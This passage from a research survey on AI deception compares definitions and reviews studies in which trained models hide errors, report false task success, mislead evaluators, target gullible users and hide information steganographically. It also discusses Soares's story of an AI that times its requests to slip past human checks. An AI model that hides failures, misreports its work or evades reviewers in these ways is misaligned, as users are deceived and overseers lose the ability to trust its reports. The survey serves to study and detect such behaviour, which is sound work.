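- The receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so.
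- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
- The receiver's belief does not match the signaller's.

Chen and colleagues are right that this avoids attributing intentions to the system, but the last condition still requires the system to have a belief. Anyone applying the definition would have to find out what that belief is, and definitions based on effects were supposed to make that unnecessary.

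The condition also allows deception to leave someone with a true belief. If the agent wrongly thinks the merging failed and reports success to win approval, the reviewer correctly believes that the accounts are merged. The report still counts as deceptive because the agent believes it is false. Elsewhere the survey describes deception as causing false beliefs, which is inconsistent with this condition.

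Chen and colleagues are more helpful on how to tell deception from hallucination, the usual name for fluent but made-up content. A chatbot that invents a reference because it has no access to real ones has made an error, even if the reference happens to impress a user. Inventing references starts to look like deception if the chatbot does it more often when it benefits from it, keeps doing it in similar situations, and changes what readers believe and do as a result. An evaluator can check for all of these without knowing what the system intends.

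### What the system was trying to do

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) keep intention in their definition of deception but try to infer it from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of who knows what, who decides what and how each decision affects the players' payoffs. Researchers can change one part of the diagram and work out what the players would then do.

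On their definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other believes the claim, the claim is false, and the first agent does not believe it. They define the two mental terms as follows:

- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false.
- An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting. Had the effect already been achieved, it would have made a different decision.

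Their main example is a war game. A commander is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the commander knows which. The commander defends or retreats, and an enemy who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The commander gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The enemy gets 1 point for attacking a weak commander or leaving a strong one alone.

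In one stable outcome, the commander always defends and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak commander gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating and being attacked. The enemy learns nothing from seeing a defence, so it still thinks there is a 90% chance that the commander is strong and does not attack.

If the enemy were never going to attack, a weak commander would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2. The weak commander therefore defends only to prevent an attack, and so intends to prevent it. The enemy acts as though it knows the commander is strong, and would have attacked had it known the commander was weak. The weak commander's own behaviour shows no belief that it is strong, because the commander defends whether strong or weak. This is therefore deception, even though nobody has said anything.

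Two further examples show what the definition excludes. In one, a submarine truthfully signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and a second submarine gets the wrong idea, which the first never intended. In the other, a tennis umpire wrongly calls a ball in and intends the player to believe the call, but the umpire believes it too.

Starace and colleagues test whether an agent intended an outcome by asking whether it would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In a version that allows for ties, it is enough that another choice would have become equally good. Suppose the reviewer of the customer records was certain to accept the work. An agent that had planned to mislead the reviewer would then have no reason to prefer the misleading report to an honest one. An agent acting from habit would still write the same column of checkmarks, so it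 didn't intend to win acceptance.

But we could also apply the test to the agent's training. If raters had been certain to approve every report, nothing in training would have favoured the checkmarks, which suggests that the habit does exist to win approval. Ward and colleagues assume that agents choose their policies, or general ways of acting, to get the highest payoff. With a language model, it isn't obvious whether the model makes that choice as it writes or whether training fixed the policy months earlier. Starace and colleagues look for intent in an algorithm's design, but that doesn't settle whether a habit is intentional when no designer wanted it.

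Thormann tries to describe what would have to be going on inside the system in terms of "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are generalised versions of beliefs and desires that don't require a mind. These internal states work together, so that the system tends to bring about what it g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one can change what the system does.

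A thermostat qualifies, in a very limited way. It can turn the heating on when it registers 16 degrees and its target is 20, and a change in either number can change what it does. A table doesn't qualify because it can't behave differently, even though its designer gave it four legs so that people could sit at it. An animal's warning call wouldn't qualify either if the same stimulus always triggered the same response.

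On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it meets three conditions:

- Its behaviour gives them a false belief, or keeps them from a true one.
- The system g-believes the truth.
- The behaviour results from a g-desire that they hold the false belief, together with a g-belief that the behaviour will make them hold it.

This rules out the thermostat, which has no states about what anyone else believes. A game-playing program could qualify even if it could only deceive opponents about moves in that one game. The definition is partly meant to help researchers decide what to look for inside a model, which is whether it represents how its words affect a reader's beliefs and whether that representation drives what it writes. Thormann has also presented the definition in an extended abstract under the name Tom-Felix Berger.

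Many experimenters use a definition of this kind. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts one from psychology, under which a model deceives if it deliberately tries to conceal or invent facts to create or maintain a belief it considers false. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, defines strategic deception as attempting to systematically cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Both definitions count failed attempts as deception, whereas Ward and Thormann require the deception to succeed.

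Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish strategic deception from reflexes such as an opossum playing dead. They think the difference depends on what the deceiver believes, and that a language model's beliefs are hard to establish. A change of context can easily alter what a model seems to believe, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An experimenter who sets up a tempting situation may therefore not know whether the model believed it was real.

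### When a mistake counts as deception

Thormann's main objection to behavioural definitions is that they fail the "error condition", which requires a definition to distinguish deception from mere error. Thormann takes this to mean that the definition should exclude most typical errors, not just some.

In the first example, it is Monday, but Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. She tells her friend John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. John makes fun of her for not knowing what day it is, so she shows him the phone, and he believes her.

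Mary has made a mistake, but her statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition because it leaves John further from what he would believe if he had all the available information. It also seems to meet Dung's condition, because John's false belief helps her avoid being mocked.

The second example concerns the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. Suppose that people on internet forums insist it does, and that a model trained on those forums represents this as true in the same way that it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and, when asked for a source, links to a forum post, which convinces the user. Although the model has only passed on its own mistake, the answer is deceptive on Tarsney's definition. It also meets Dung's condition if the model has a goal of pleasing users and backing up its answers serves that goal.

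Thormann concedes that neither definition was meant to describe strategic deception. Tarsney defined deceptive statements to protect the people who read them, and a user who looks for the emoji needs protection from the answer whatever the model believes. Dung defined a minimal capability and agrees that, for systems with beliefs, those beliefs matter more to deception than whether the behaviour serves a goal. So the examples show that neither account would work as a definition of strategic deception, but they don't refute either one.

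A convincing hallucination is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, because it moves people away from their better-informed beliefs. Yet Tarsney also treats hallucination and deception as different problems. Tarsney describes hallucination as a problem of capability, which should shrink as models improve, and deception as a problem of alignment, meaning whether a system does what people want, which may get worse. The word "misleading", which Tarsney also uses, would fit the definition better than "deceptive".

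The examples also don't show that a definition has to mention beliefs to meet the error condition, since Evans and colleagues' account of AI lies handles both without doing so. If Mary's phone had shown the right date, she would have said it was Monday, even though John might then have laughed at her. If the forums had been right about the emoji, the model would presumably have been right too. In both cases, what the speaker says depends on the information it has, which isn't true of a lie on their account.

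### Five cases under each definition

The table below applies the definitions to five cases:

- **Planned lie:** The agent knows it skipped merging the customer records and writes "Task complete" so that the reviewer will accept the work.
- **Sycophancy:** A user says that antibiotics cure flu, and a chatbot agrees because agreeing earned high ratings in training.
- **Hallucinated fact:** A chatbot makes up a court ruling, just once, and the user believes it.
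- **Honest error:** The model says there is a seahorse emoji.
- **Skipped-task report:** The agent writes the same "Task complete" report from habit, but would admit that it hadn't merged the accounts if someone asked.

Dung's condition is about what a system is capable of, so the table stretches it to cover single acts.

| Definition | Planned lie | Sycophancy | Hallucinated fact | Honest error | Skipped-task report |
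|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes, if part of a pattern | Yes | No | Yes, as a copied misconception | Yes |
| Tarsney | Yes, if private records count as available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if private records count as available |
| Evans and colleagues, negligent falsehood | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system should have known | Yes, if the system should have known | Yes, because of "Task complete" |
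| Evans and colleagues, AI lie | Yes | Yes, if it agrees whatever the facts | No | No | Yes, if the habit ignores the facts |
| Dung | Yes | Yes, if the false belief wins approval | No | Yes, if convincing users serves its goals | Yes, if the false belief wins approval |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the model believes otherwise | No | No | Yes, if the habit reliably pays |
| Ward and colleagues | Yes | Depends on whether the test covers training | No | No | Depends on whether the test covers training |
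| Thormann | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Park and colleagues exclude accidents, but they list the repetition of common misconceptions among their examples of learned deception. The emoji case fits their definition because the model learned that misconception from people.

Thormann's definition would classify sycophancy and the skipped-task report differently if the system adjusted its words to what each person was likely to believe. For example, an agent that lists its checkmarks for a hurried reviewer, but admits skipping the task to one who reads the logs, would be much harder to describe as following a fixed habit. The definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* classifies all five cases the same way as Thormann's.

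A definition can also require knowledge without requiring a plan. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, holds that an agent deceives only if it misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. The skipped-task report could meet this condition, because the agent can immediately say what it left out when asked. But the agent may work out that it skipped the merging only when the question prompts it to check its record. In that case, it had no accurate picture to withhold when it wrote the report.

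Definitions based on what the system gains seem the most useful for habits like this one, since they don't require anyone to show that the system planned to deceive. But they share a weakness with functional accounts of animal deception, because a reviewer can't tell from the report alone how the habit arose.

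## How can a system come to hide problems that nothing told it to hide?

Training can teach a system to hide problems whenever the people who score its work can't see everything it did. Any behavior that hides a fault from them raises the score, so training makes that behavior more likely, even if the system doesn't know that anyone is checking.

### Faults collect where reviewers don't look

Suppose a new coding agent makes ten kinds of mistake, and the reviewers who score it during training notice seven of them. The agent loses points for those seven, so training gradually removes them. The other three don't affect its score, so they stay. By the end, the agent makes only mistakes its reviewers miss, so its work looks perfect to them even though it hasn't learned to hide anything.

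An agent can learn to hide problems when its behaviour affects what reviewers notice. It tries many variations during training, and in some runs it happens to make a mistake and leave out the error message that would have revealed it. The reviewers see nothing wrong, so they score the run higher than one that showed the error. The training algorithm uses only the score, not the reason for it, so it makes the behaviour in that run slightly more likely, including the omission. After thousands of repetitions, the agent can come to leave out error messages routinely.

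Doing the work properly would also raise the score, but if the work is hard and the omission is easy, training will probably come across the omission first. This fits Greenblatt's observation that models tended to skip the tricky parts of a task.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used an early form of RLHF in which people compared short clips and judged less than 1% of what the programs did. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot was trained this way to grasp a ball. The robot put its hand between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

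OpenAI wrote that such behaviour can "trick the evaluators", but the program had only learned to move a hand. Nothing suggests that it represented the evaluators, let alone their beliefs.

### The gap between true and believed value

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of this problem. Each run of the agent has a true value, which is the score a reviewer would give it after seeing everything that happened. The reviewer sees only part of the run, such as a log, and has to guess the rest. The believed value is the average of the true values of all the runs that might have happened, weighted by how likely the reviewer thinks each one is.

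When the reviewer compares two runs, the probability of preferring the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the first run's believed value minus the second's, and β measures how consistently the reviewer picks the better-looking run. With enough comparisons, we can estimate these believed values. They match the true values when the reviewer sees everything, so the comparisons show which behaviour is best. But when the reviewer sees only part of a run, training favours whatever looks best.

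Suppose an agent has to install some software. The installation works 60% of the time, and a success is worth 10 points and a failure −5. If the agent keeps an honest log, its work is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 5) = 4 points on average. The reviewer can see which runs failed, so the agent's average score is also 4.

A second agent leaves errors out of its log, and the reviewer assumes a run succeeded if its log shows no errors. This agent's runs are still worth 4 points on average, but the reviewer now gives every run 10. The reviewer overrates each failed run by 15 points, and 40% of runs fail, so the average overestimate is 6 points.

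Training also stops favouring agents that succeed more often. An agent that hides its errors and succeeds only 10% of the time is worth −3.5 points, but it too scores 10.

Hiding raises the score less when the reviewer is more sceptical. Suppose successes and failures leave the same log, and the reviewer thinks there is a probability q that the installation worked. Each run then scores 15q − 5, which is more than the honest score of 4 only if q is above 0.6, the real success rate. So in this example, hiding beats honesty only when the reviewer overestimates how often the agent succeeds.

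Lang and colleagues make a similar but more general point, that a reviewer who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would give it the right score on average without looking at any logs. They call this case unrealistic. It is especially so during training, because the agent keeps changing, and a level of trust that was right at the start may be too high later.

In the paper's version of the installation example, the log still reports successes, so an unsuspicious reviewer assumes from a silent run that the agent never tried, and gives it 0 points instead of the −5 for a reported failure. With the numbers above, hiding failures then scores 6 points, which is less than the earlier 10 but more than the 4 for honesty.

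The reviewer may also dislike hidden failures more than visible ones. If the reviewer scores a hidden failure at −10, an agent benefits from hiding one only if the reviewer thinks there is less than a 50% chance that silence means a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated reviewer, the agents switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the theory predicted.

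### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong. Both compare the agent with a reference, usually the behaviour that is really best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** The reviewer overestimates the agent's work by more on average, and the work has a higher believed value.
- **Overjustification:** The reviewer underestimates the agent's work by less on average, but the work has a lower true value.

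The agent that omits errors engages in deceptive inflation. Its work is worth 4 points, the same as the honest agent's, but it scores 10 instead of 4, which raises the average overestimate from 0 to 6. An agent can therefore deceive in this sense without doing worse work.

Overjustification is harder to recognise, because giving a reviewer more information is usually good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

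"When Your AIs Deceive You: Challenges of Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning from Human ..." proves that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur if training settles on behaviour that isn't really the best, and the best behaviour doesn't get the top score. The chosen behaviour then has a higher believed value than the best behaviour but a lower true value, so the gap between believed and true value is larger for the chosen behaviour. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. It can be larger only if the average overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or the average underestimate is lower, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer.

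Their second example concerns software that reports errors but prints nothing when it installs successfully. The agent can turn on a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but the reviewer would rather not read it. Suppose the success rate and points are the same as before, and the detailed log takes 1 point off each success. A reviewer who sees no message has to guess whether the installation worked or the agent skipped it. Skipping it is worth 0 points.

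| What the agent does | True value | Score if the reviewer thinks silence means success 50% of the time | Score if the reviewer thinks silence means success 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the ordinary log | 4 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 5 | 2 |

With the more trusting reviewer, training favours skipping the job. This is deceptive inflation, and it also counts as overjustification, because the reviewer no longer underrates quiet successes and the true value has fallen. With the warier reviewer, training favours the detailed log, which is overjustification alone. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, the agent likewise skipped the installation when the reviewer was 90% confident that silence meant success, and used the detailed log when the reviewer was 10% confident.

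Training would not lead to the ordinary log at any level of trust, even though that log is the best option. An agent that tries the installation gets a silent log only if the installation succeeds, while an agent that skips it always gets one. Skipping the merge in the customer records could have been rewarded in the same way, because a step that never ran produces no error messages.

Making the reviewer more suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. In another simulation, the installation had only a 10% chance of working, so the agent should have stopped after an easy first step worth 1 point. But the reviewer was 90% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure, and therefore scored stopping at −4.4. Trying openly scored −2.5 on average, so training favoured an attempt that would probably fail.

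Developers could try to correct for what reviewers can't see. Lang and colleagues took four simulations in which ordinary training had gone wrong and gave the learning algorithm a full description of the reviewer's beliefs. In three of them, the agent then chose the best behaviour, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the reviewer's choices couldn't show whether the two outcomes were equally good.

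The theory describes where training would end up with unlimited comparisons, but real training uses far fewer. Real reviewers also don't work out probabilities for everything that might have happened. But the model leaves out the fact that agents often describe their own work, which probably makes matters worse. In the model, what the reviewer sees depends only on the state of the computer. The agent with the customer records wrote the report itself, which gave it many more ways to create a false impression.

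Lang and colleagues use Park and colleagues' definition of deception, and their mathematics does not refer to the agent's beliefs or desires. The theory therefore applies equally to an agent that plans to fool the reviewer and to one that has only learned a habit that was rewarded.

### A photograph hidden in a map

A system can also learn to hide information when no person is scoring it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a program that turns aerial photographs into street maps and maps back into photographs, trained on about 1,000 of each. It was trained to make maps that a second network, which was learning to tell real maps from generated ones, would classify as real, and to reproduce the original photograph after converting it into a map and back.

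These requirements conflict, because a street map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. Many photographs could match the same map, so the program shouldn't have been able to recover the right one.

Yet the program reconstructed the photographs almost perfectly. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared when the program converted the map back into a photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked blank.

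Further tests showed that this pattern carried the missing details. Changing the brightness of the map's pixels by about 3 levels out of 256, too little to see, ruined the reconstruction, and so did saving the map as a compressed JPEG. Smoother changes over larger areas had much less effect. The researchers also edited a tree into the photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the program produced a photograph with both trees.

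The program's two halves had adapted to each other. As training continued, the half that turned maps into photographs responded to fainter and fainter signals, which made them easier to hide. Engineers later used this ability deliberately. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey of methods for hiding data in images, describes a scheme based on the same kind of program.

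Chu and colleagues say that the program learned to "cheat", but it is less clear that it deceived anyone. The signal had to be faint because the other network would have classified a map with visible notes about rooftops as fake. A researcher who saw only the accurate reconstructions might also have concluded that the program had learned to draw unusually informative maps, but training never rewarded the program for causing that belief. On the functional account, the false belief would be a side effect, whereas the robot hand scored well only because people thought it was holding the ball.

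As one remedy, the researchers planned to explore adding an extra channel to the map file for details that don't belong on a map. The program could then pass both tests without hiding anything in the picture.

### Can innocent steps add up to deception?

If training can teach deception by accident, developers might try to train it out. Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this could fail even if they suppressed every thought that looked deceptive. Deceiving people may still be an effective way for the AI to reach its goals, and an AI that is good at solving problems will tend to find effective ways.

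Soares illustrates this with a story about a future AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it so that any thought about getting around human checks gets shut down. The AI notices that very long instructions cause delays, and it estimates from past delays that the next set might block the laboratory for 200 years. The delays occur because people are reading the instructions and deciding whether to reject them. The AI can't think about that, but it can look for ways to avoid delays.

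The AI's first attempts keep stopping because they come too close to the forbidden subject. A part of the AI that monitors its progress treats this as an ordinary fault and tries translating the problem into an abstract one, a method that has worked before. The situation becomes a network of connected points, some of which stand for the human operators, with numbers for how carefully each one checks. The AI searches the network for a solution and finds one, sending a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The training against deception has no effect because it never covered abstract networks.

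Each of these steps is useful elsewhere, so Soares thinks developers couldn't train them away without crippling the AI. They would instead have to build an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, or understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods begin to combine in a harmful way.

It is hard to say whether the AI in the story intends to deceive anyone. Its goal is to avoid delays, and its planning doesn't take into account what the operators will believe. But its network includes how carefully they check, and its plan works by exploiting this. The plan also serves more to evade inspection than to create a false belief, although operators who assumed their checks were working would be mistaken.

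In the comments on *Deep Deceptiveness*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the setup in the story was bound to fail because the AI uses all its intelligence to solve the biology problem and none to be honest. Its honesty consists only of blocked thoughts. He argues that an AI that also wanted to be honest would look for hidden deception in its own plans and be glad to find it. Byrnes compares this AI to a person who has two strong desires and makes time for both.

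Another commenter replied that such a desire would be hard to instil because deception takes many forms, whereas it is fairly clear what counts as inventing something. Simple penalties might produce only reflexes that the AI would later work around. Byrnes accepts much of this and admits to having no reliable method. Penalising an AI for deception might also just teach it not to get caught.

A similar proposal is to have the AI check whether its plans are deceptive, including any plans to get around the check. The commenter who suggested it compares this with a firm whose staff refuse to break certain rules. If someone proposed letting a computer choose the firm's next steps and hiring contractors to carry them out, the staff would ask whether this was a way around the rules. But the check has to recognise deception in any form the AI can invent, and building such a check may be as hard as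 making the AI honest.

These objections are strong against the idea that an intelligent AI must become deceptive, but Soares's story is meant to support a narrower claim, that suppressing deceptive thoughts isn't enough. Byrnes largely agrees with that claim, since he also calls for more than suppression.

The story is weaker as evidence of what AI systems will do, and Soares calls it fanciful and unlikely. Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the AI's easiest way around the block would be something as elaborate as an abstract network, and Soares conceded that the question was fair. A later reviewer on the page for *Deep Deceptiveness* praises the argument but thinks it could be developed with less reliance on stories.

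### Is selection a kind of aim?

In the installation example, training keeps the habit of omitting errors because the reviewer is mistaken. An agent with the habit scores 6 points more than an honest one, but both would score 4 if the reviewer could see the errors. The reviewer's false belief therefore explains why the habit exists, which is what the functional definition of deception requires. By contrast, training failed to remove the three unnoticed mistakes in the first example, but it never favoured them over doing the job correctly.

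Training favours whatever wins approval, so it favours misleading people only when that wins approval. Once the white lines exposed the fake grasp, training no longer favoured it. One might object that training therefore doesn't aim to mislead, but most human deceivers also mislead people only to get something else. A con artist wants money and would presumably take it without lying if the victim offered it.

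A better objection is that the con artist chooses the lie by predicting what the victim will believe. The training algorithm makes no such prediction and only strengthens behaviour that has already scored well. The closest thing to a prediction comes from the learned model of the reviewers' preferences, which predicts which run they will choose, not what they will believe about it.

Nobody else has to aim to mislead either. The reviewers want good work and are the ones misled. The developers decide what the reviewers see and how the reviewers' choices affect the agent, but they use approval because they hope it will track good work. The agent may have only a habit. Like a firefly's flash, that habit can have the function of misleading others without anyone aiming to mislead them.

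If the agent itself looks for ways past the reviewer, as the AI in Soares's story does, then the agent rather than the training process finds the misleading behaviour, and it can keep finding more after training ends. An agent with a fixed habit can't do this, so a new check that exposes the habit should keep exposing it. But if developers use the check to score further training, they restart the selection process, and the agent may learn a habit that the check misses.

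## What do experiments and incidents show?

Training a model to win people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing without making it better at the task. Researchers have found this effect with human evaluators and in a simulated shop, and users of commercial coding agents describe something similar. These results are weaker evidence about whether a model aims to mislead, because a trained habit would explain most of them equally well. A few incidents from 2026 are harder to explain as habit, because the agents wrote instructions about hiding mistakes or concealed what they had done when someone challenged them.

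### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether RLHF teaches a model to do better work or only to make its work look right. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for instance by telling them to deceive people or training them on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues used common training methods and did not steer the models towards deception.

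In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements. Nobody told either group whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

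For the question task, the researchers tried basing the reward on people's judgements of similar arguments and, separately, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs to do the same for the programming task. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

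Correctness barely changed under any of these rewards, but approval rose:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

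The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators weren't putting in less effort either, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more correct, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

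On the question task, the models invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because made-up economic statistics seemed to support it.

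The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up following the code and relied on their tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

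No person read the model's programs during training. The reward depended on two automatic tests, which didn't measure readability, so training can't have favoured tangled logic for confusing people. On the functional account of deception, the code misled the evaluators by accident. The persuasive arguments are a better candidate for deception, because people's preferences shaped their reward, so training could favour an argument for convincing people.

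### A probe that caught only planted deception

Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended", meaning that the developers didn't intend it. They looked for a sign of it inside the model using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already used a probe to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. That probe scored 99.3% on a measure where 50% is guesswork and 100% means it ranks every flawed program as more suspicious than every sound one.

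Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model. They made the probe more flexible, tested many settings and kept the best result, but it was still not much better than guessing.

A trigger switches the sleeper agent between two ways of working, so a probe may only need to detect which one is active. The RLHF model has no such switch. It may write good and bad programs in the same way, without representing the bad ones as bad, in which case the probe had nothing to detect.

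That would fit the view that the model had no plan to mislead anyone, but the result doesn't prove it. The experiment used one family of probes on a fairly small model, and another method might have found something. The result does show that a method's success against planted deception is poor evidence that it will catch misleading work arising from ordinary training.

### Learning from a thumbs-up

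Evaluators are paid to find the truth, but ordinary users may just want good news, and companies can also train models on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users played by other language models.

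In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, it often told them the booking had gone through. At other times it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book, or suggested the trip might not be a good idea, for instance because of the weather in New York.

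The false confirmation is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the error message was in the text the assistant was responding to, and the assistant became more likely to contradict it as training went on.

Another setting gives more reason to suspect a strategy. Users asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging the habit. In training, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the others sensible advice. Adapting a message to its audience is usually a sign of strategic deception.

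But the chatbot may not have understood that these users were easy to influence. In the main version of the experiment, their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When Williams and colleagues removed those hints, the chatbot still learned to target them, so it could apparently use whatever cue set them apart. Targeting users this way can look like a judgement about them even if it is only a learned response to a cue.

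Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In one, a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant then stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to steer users away from booking instead. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't reduce the harmful therapy advice by much, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which could easily reassure a developer who looked only at those scores.

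Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in these experiments, and they admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Their results show what training can produce if some users give this sort of feedback, but not how many real users do. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar behaviour, so the finding isn't limited to one small model.

### Does the model still know the truth?

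A model that gives false answers after training might no longer represent the facts accurately, or it might still represent them accurately but no longer report them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two possibilities using an AI shopping assistant.

A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a phone with 5G. The researchers looked at the cheapest product available and varied what the assistant knew about it. In one version the product had the feature, in another it lacked it, and in a third the assistant had no information either way. They then counted how often the assistant claimed that the feature was there, before and after RLHF for customer satisfaction. These are the results for the model Llama-3-8B:

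| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when it didn't. After training, the difference was 30 points. The assistant's claims depended much less on the product and much more on pleasing the customer, so the false ones come close to what Evans and colleagues call an AI lie.

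Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims.

Suppose the model gives two phones a 90% chance of having 5G and two others a 10% chance. If it says that only the likely pair have 5G, its claims match its beliefs and the index is 0. If it says that only the unlikely pair have it, the index is also 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, but in reverse. Liang and colleagues treat this reversed pattern as lying. If it claims 5G for one phone from each pair, its claims don't correlate with its beliefs and the index is 1.

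RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

That is good evidence against honest error, but it doesn't separate indifference from lying as neatly as the name of the index suggests. A dishonest salesman who knows which phones lack 5G, but says that nearly all of them have it, would also get a high score, because his claims hardly depend on his beliefs. He says the same thing about phones with and without 5G. The index identifies a liar only if he tends to say the opposite of what he believes, and a salesman has little reason to deny that a phone has 5G when it does.

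The researchers also measured how different kinds of misleading talk affected customers' decisions. Before RLHF, paltering (misleading people with true statements) and unsupported claims did about the same harm. Afterwards, the estimated loss from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, while the loss from unsupported claims hardly changed. A rule against lying, as lying is usually defined, would therefore miss the most harmful habit they measured.

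These labels are less reliable than the figures for false claims. Another AI model decided which replies contained paltering, and people who labelled a sample of replies often disagreed with one another. But whenever at least 80% of the people agreed, the AI judge matched the majority.

### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

A model's written reasoning might reveal its aim. Williams and colleagues looked for the aim of their chatbot therapist by giving it a private space to reason before it replied. Its training hadn't involved written reasoning, so no one had rewarded it for reasoning in any particular way.

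When the model was about to encourage a harmful habit, its reasoning almost always appealed to the user's well-being. The reasoning sometimes misread the user's situation to make the advice look justified, and quite often described manipulating or deceiving the user as for the user's own good. Explicitly harmful motives rarely appeared.

The chatbot gave this advice to users like these because doing so had earned a thumbs-up in training. Taken literally, some of these passages show a well-meaning plan to deceive, but concern for users' well-being doesn't explain why the chatbot didn't give the same advice to users who wouldn't reward it. Williams and colleagues compare the chatbot's reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, who can build elaborate arguments for what they were already inclined to do.

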